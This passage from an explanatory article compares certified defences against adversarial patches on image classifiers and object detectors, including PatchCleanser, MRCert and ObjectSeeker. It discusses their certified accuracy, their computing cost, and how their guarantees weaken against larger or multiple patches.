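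In the worst case, an attacker can defeat the vote by letting one more mask give the correct label. The correct label then occurs seven times, and the false label wins the majority. The claimed 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that guarantees an alarm, not a correct label. CertMask may therefore have certified something closer to detection than to recovery.

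Lyu and colleagues also present the single round as a large saving, because the number of classifier runs grows with the number of masks rather than its square. But by their own formula, these settings need 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks has only 666 combinations of one or two masks to check.

PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image in Xiang and colleagues' tests. With the smallest number of masks they tried, it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. With fewer masks, each one has to be larger, so it hides more of the object.

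Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a particular image is safe. Certifying that image requires its true label, which a camera does not supply. The classifier's own prediction can't replace the true label when an attack has succeeded. On a successfully attacked copy of a certified image, the mask over the patch restores the correct label, so the masked predictions can't all match the prediction for the unmasked image.

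MRCert, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, uses up to four masks at once to get round this problem. It can certify a new image, assuming the image is clean or contains one patch. On ImageNet, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images that a 16-pixel patch had caused the classifier to mislabel, and for 24.8% with a 32-pixel patch, while PatchCURE could certify none of them.

### Larger patches and several patches

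A size limit is easier to state than a definition of normal, but an attacker doesn't have to respect it. A poster that fills 1% of the image at four metres fills about 4% at two metres. If the patch is larger than the defender assumed, there may be no mask that covers it, and the guarantee no longer applies. It is safer to assume a larger patch, but this requires larger masks.

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 pixel patch and to 20.5% for a 112 × 112 pixel patch, which fills a quarter of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a nearly linear decline with patch size for a different defence, which guarantees only that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few guesses.

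Certified accuracy also depends on the assumed patch shape. In a test on 500 images, Xiang and colleagues used six mask shapes to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when they assumed a square patch.

Two patches are harder to handle than one patch with the same total area. The defence has to cover both at once, so certification requires the correct answer under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, the number of combinations rises from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each and 63.2% for one patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor another recent defence could certify any images against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels. A garment covered in a repeating adversarial pattern is harder still, because a mask large enough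 to hide the pattern would hide most of the person.

### Guarantees for object detectors

PatchGuard and PatchCleanser protect image classifiers. *ObjectSeeker* offers a guarantee against hiding attacks for object detectors. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the object detector on the other, then swaps sides. Ten lines in each direction would require 40 runs, plus one on the full image.

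For the pedestrian with the cardboard square, masking the image below a horizontal line just above the square removes the whole patch and leaves the head and shoulders visible. If the object detector detects a person from that part, ObjectSeeker adds the box to its output unless it repeats a detection from the full image. The patch cannot suppress the new box because the masked image does not contain the patch.

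ObjectSeeker can run without knowing the patch's size, shape or position. But to certify that it will find a particular person, the defender still has to specify which patches to consider, because no guarantee can cover an unlimited attacker. The guarantee also constrains the position of the reported box only loosely. A person counts as found if the box has the right label and covers more than a chosen share of the person's true box, so a box around the head may be enough.

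The earlier certified defence, DetectorGuard, could certify about 30% of the objects in VOC and 10% of those in COCO, even when the patch covered only 1% of the image and had to be far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* reports certifying two to six times as many objects, a gain of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, while losing about 1% in performance on clean images. Many objects still have no guarantee, especially in varied scenes like those in COCO. The guarantee also does not cover appearing attacks. Because ObjectSeeker adds boxes from every partial view, a patch that imitates a person could still add a false person to the output.

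Jing and colleagues object that ObjectSeeker will have trouble with large or multiple patches, because it needs at least one partial view without any patch. If one patch is at the top left of a pedestrian and another at the bottom right, a vertical or horizontal line between them leaves one patch on each side. A line that puts both patches on the same side leaves only a patch-free strip at the edge of the image, which may show too little of the pedestrian for the object detector to recognise.
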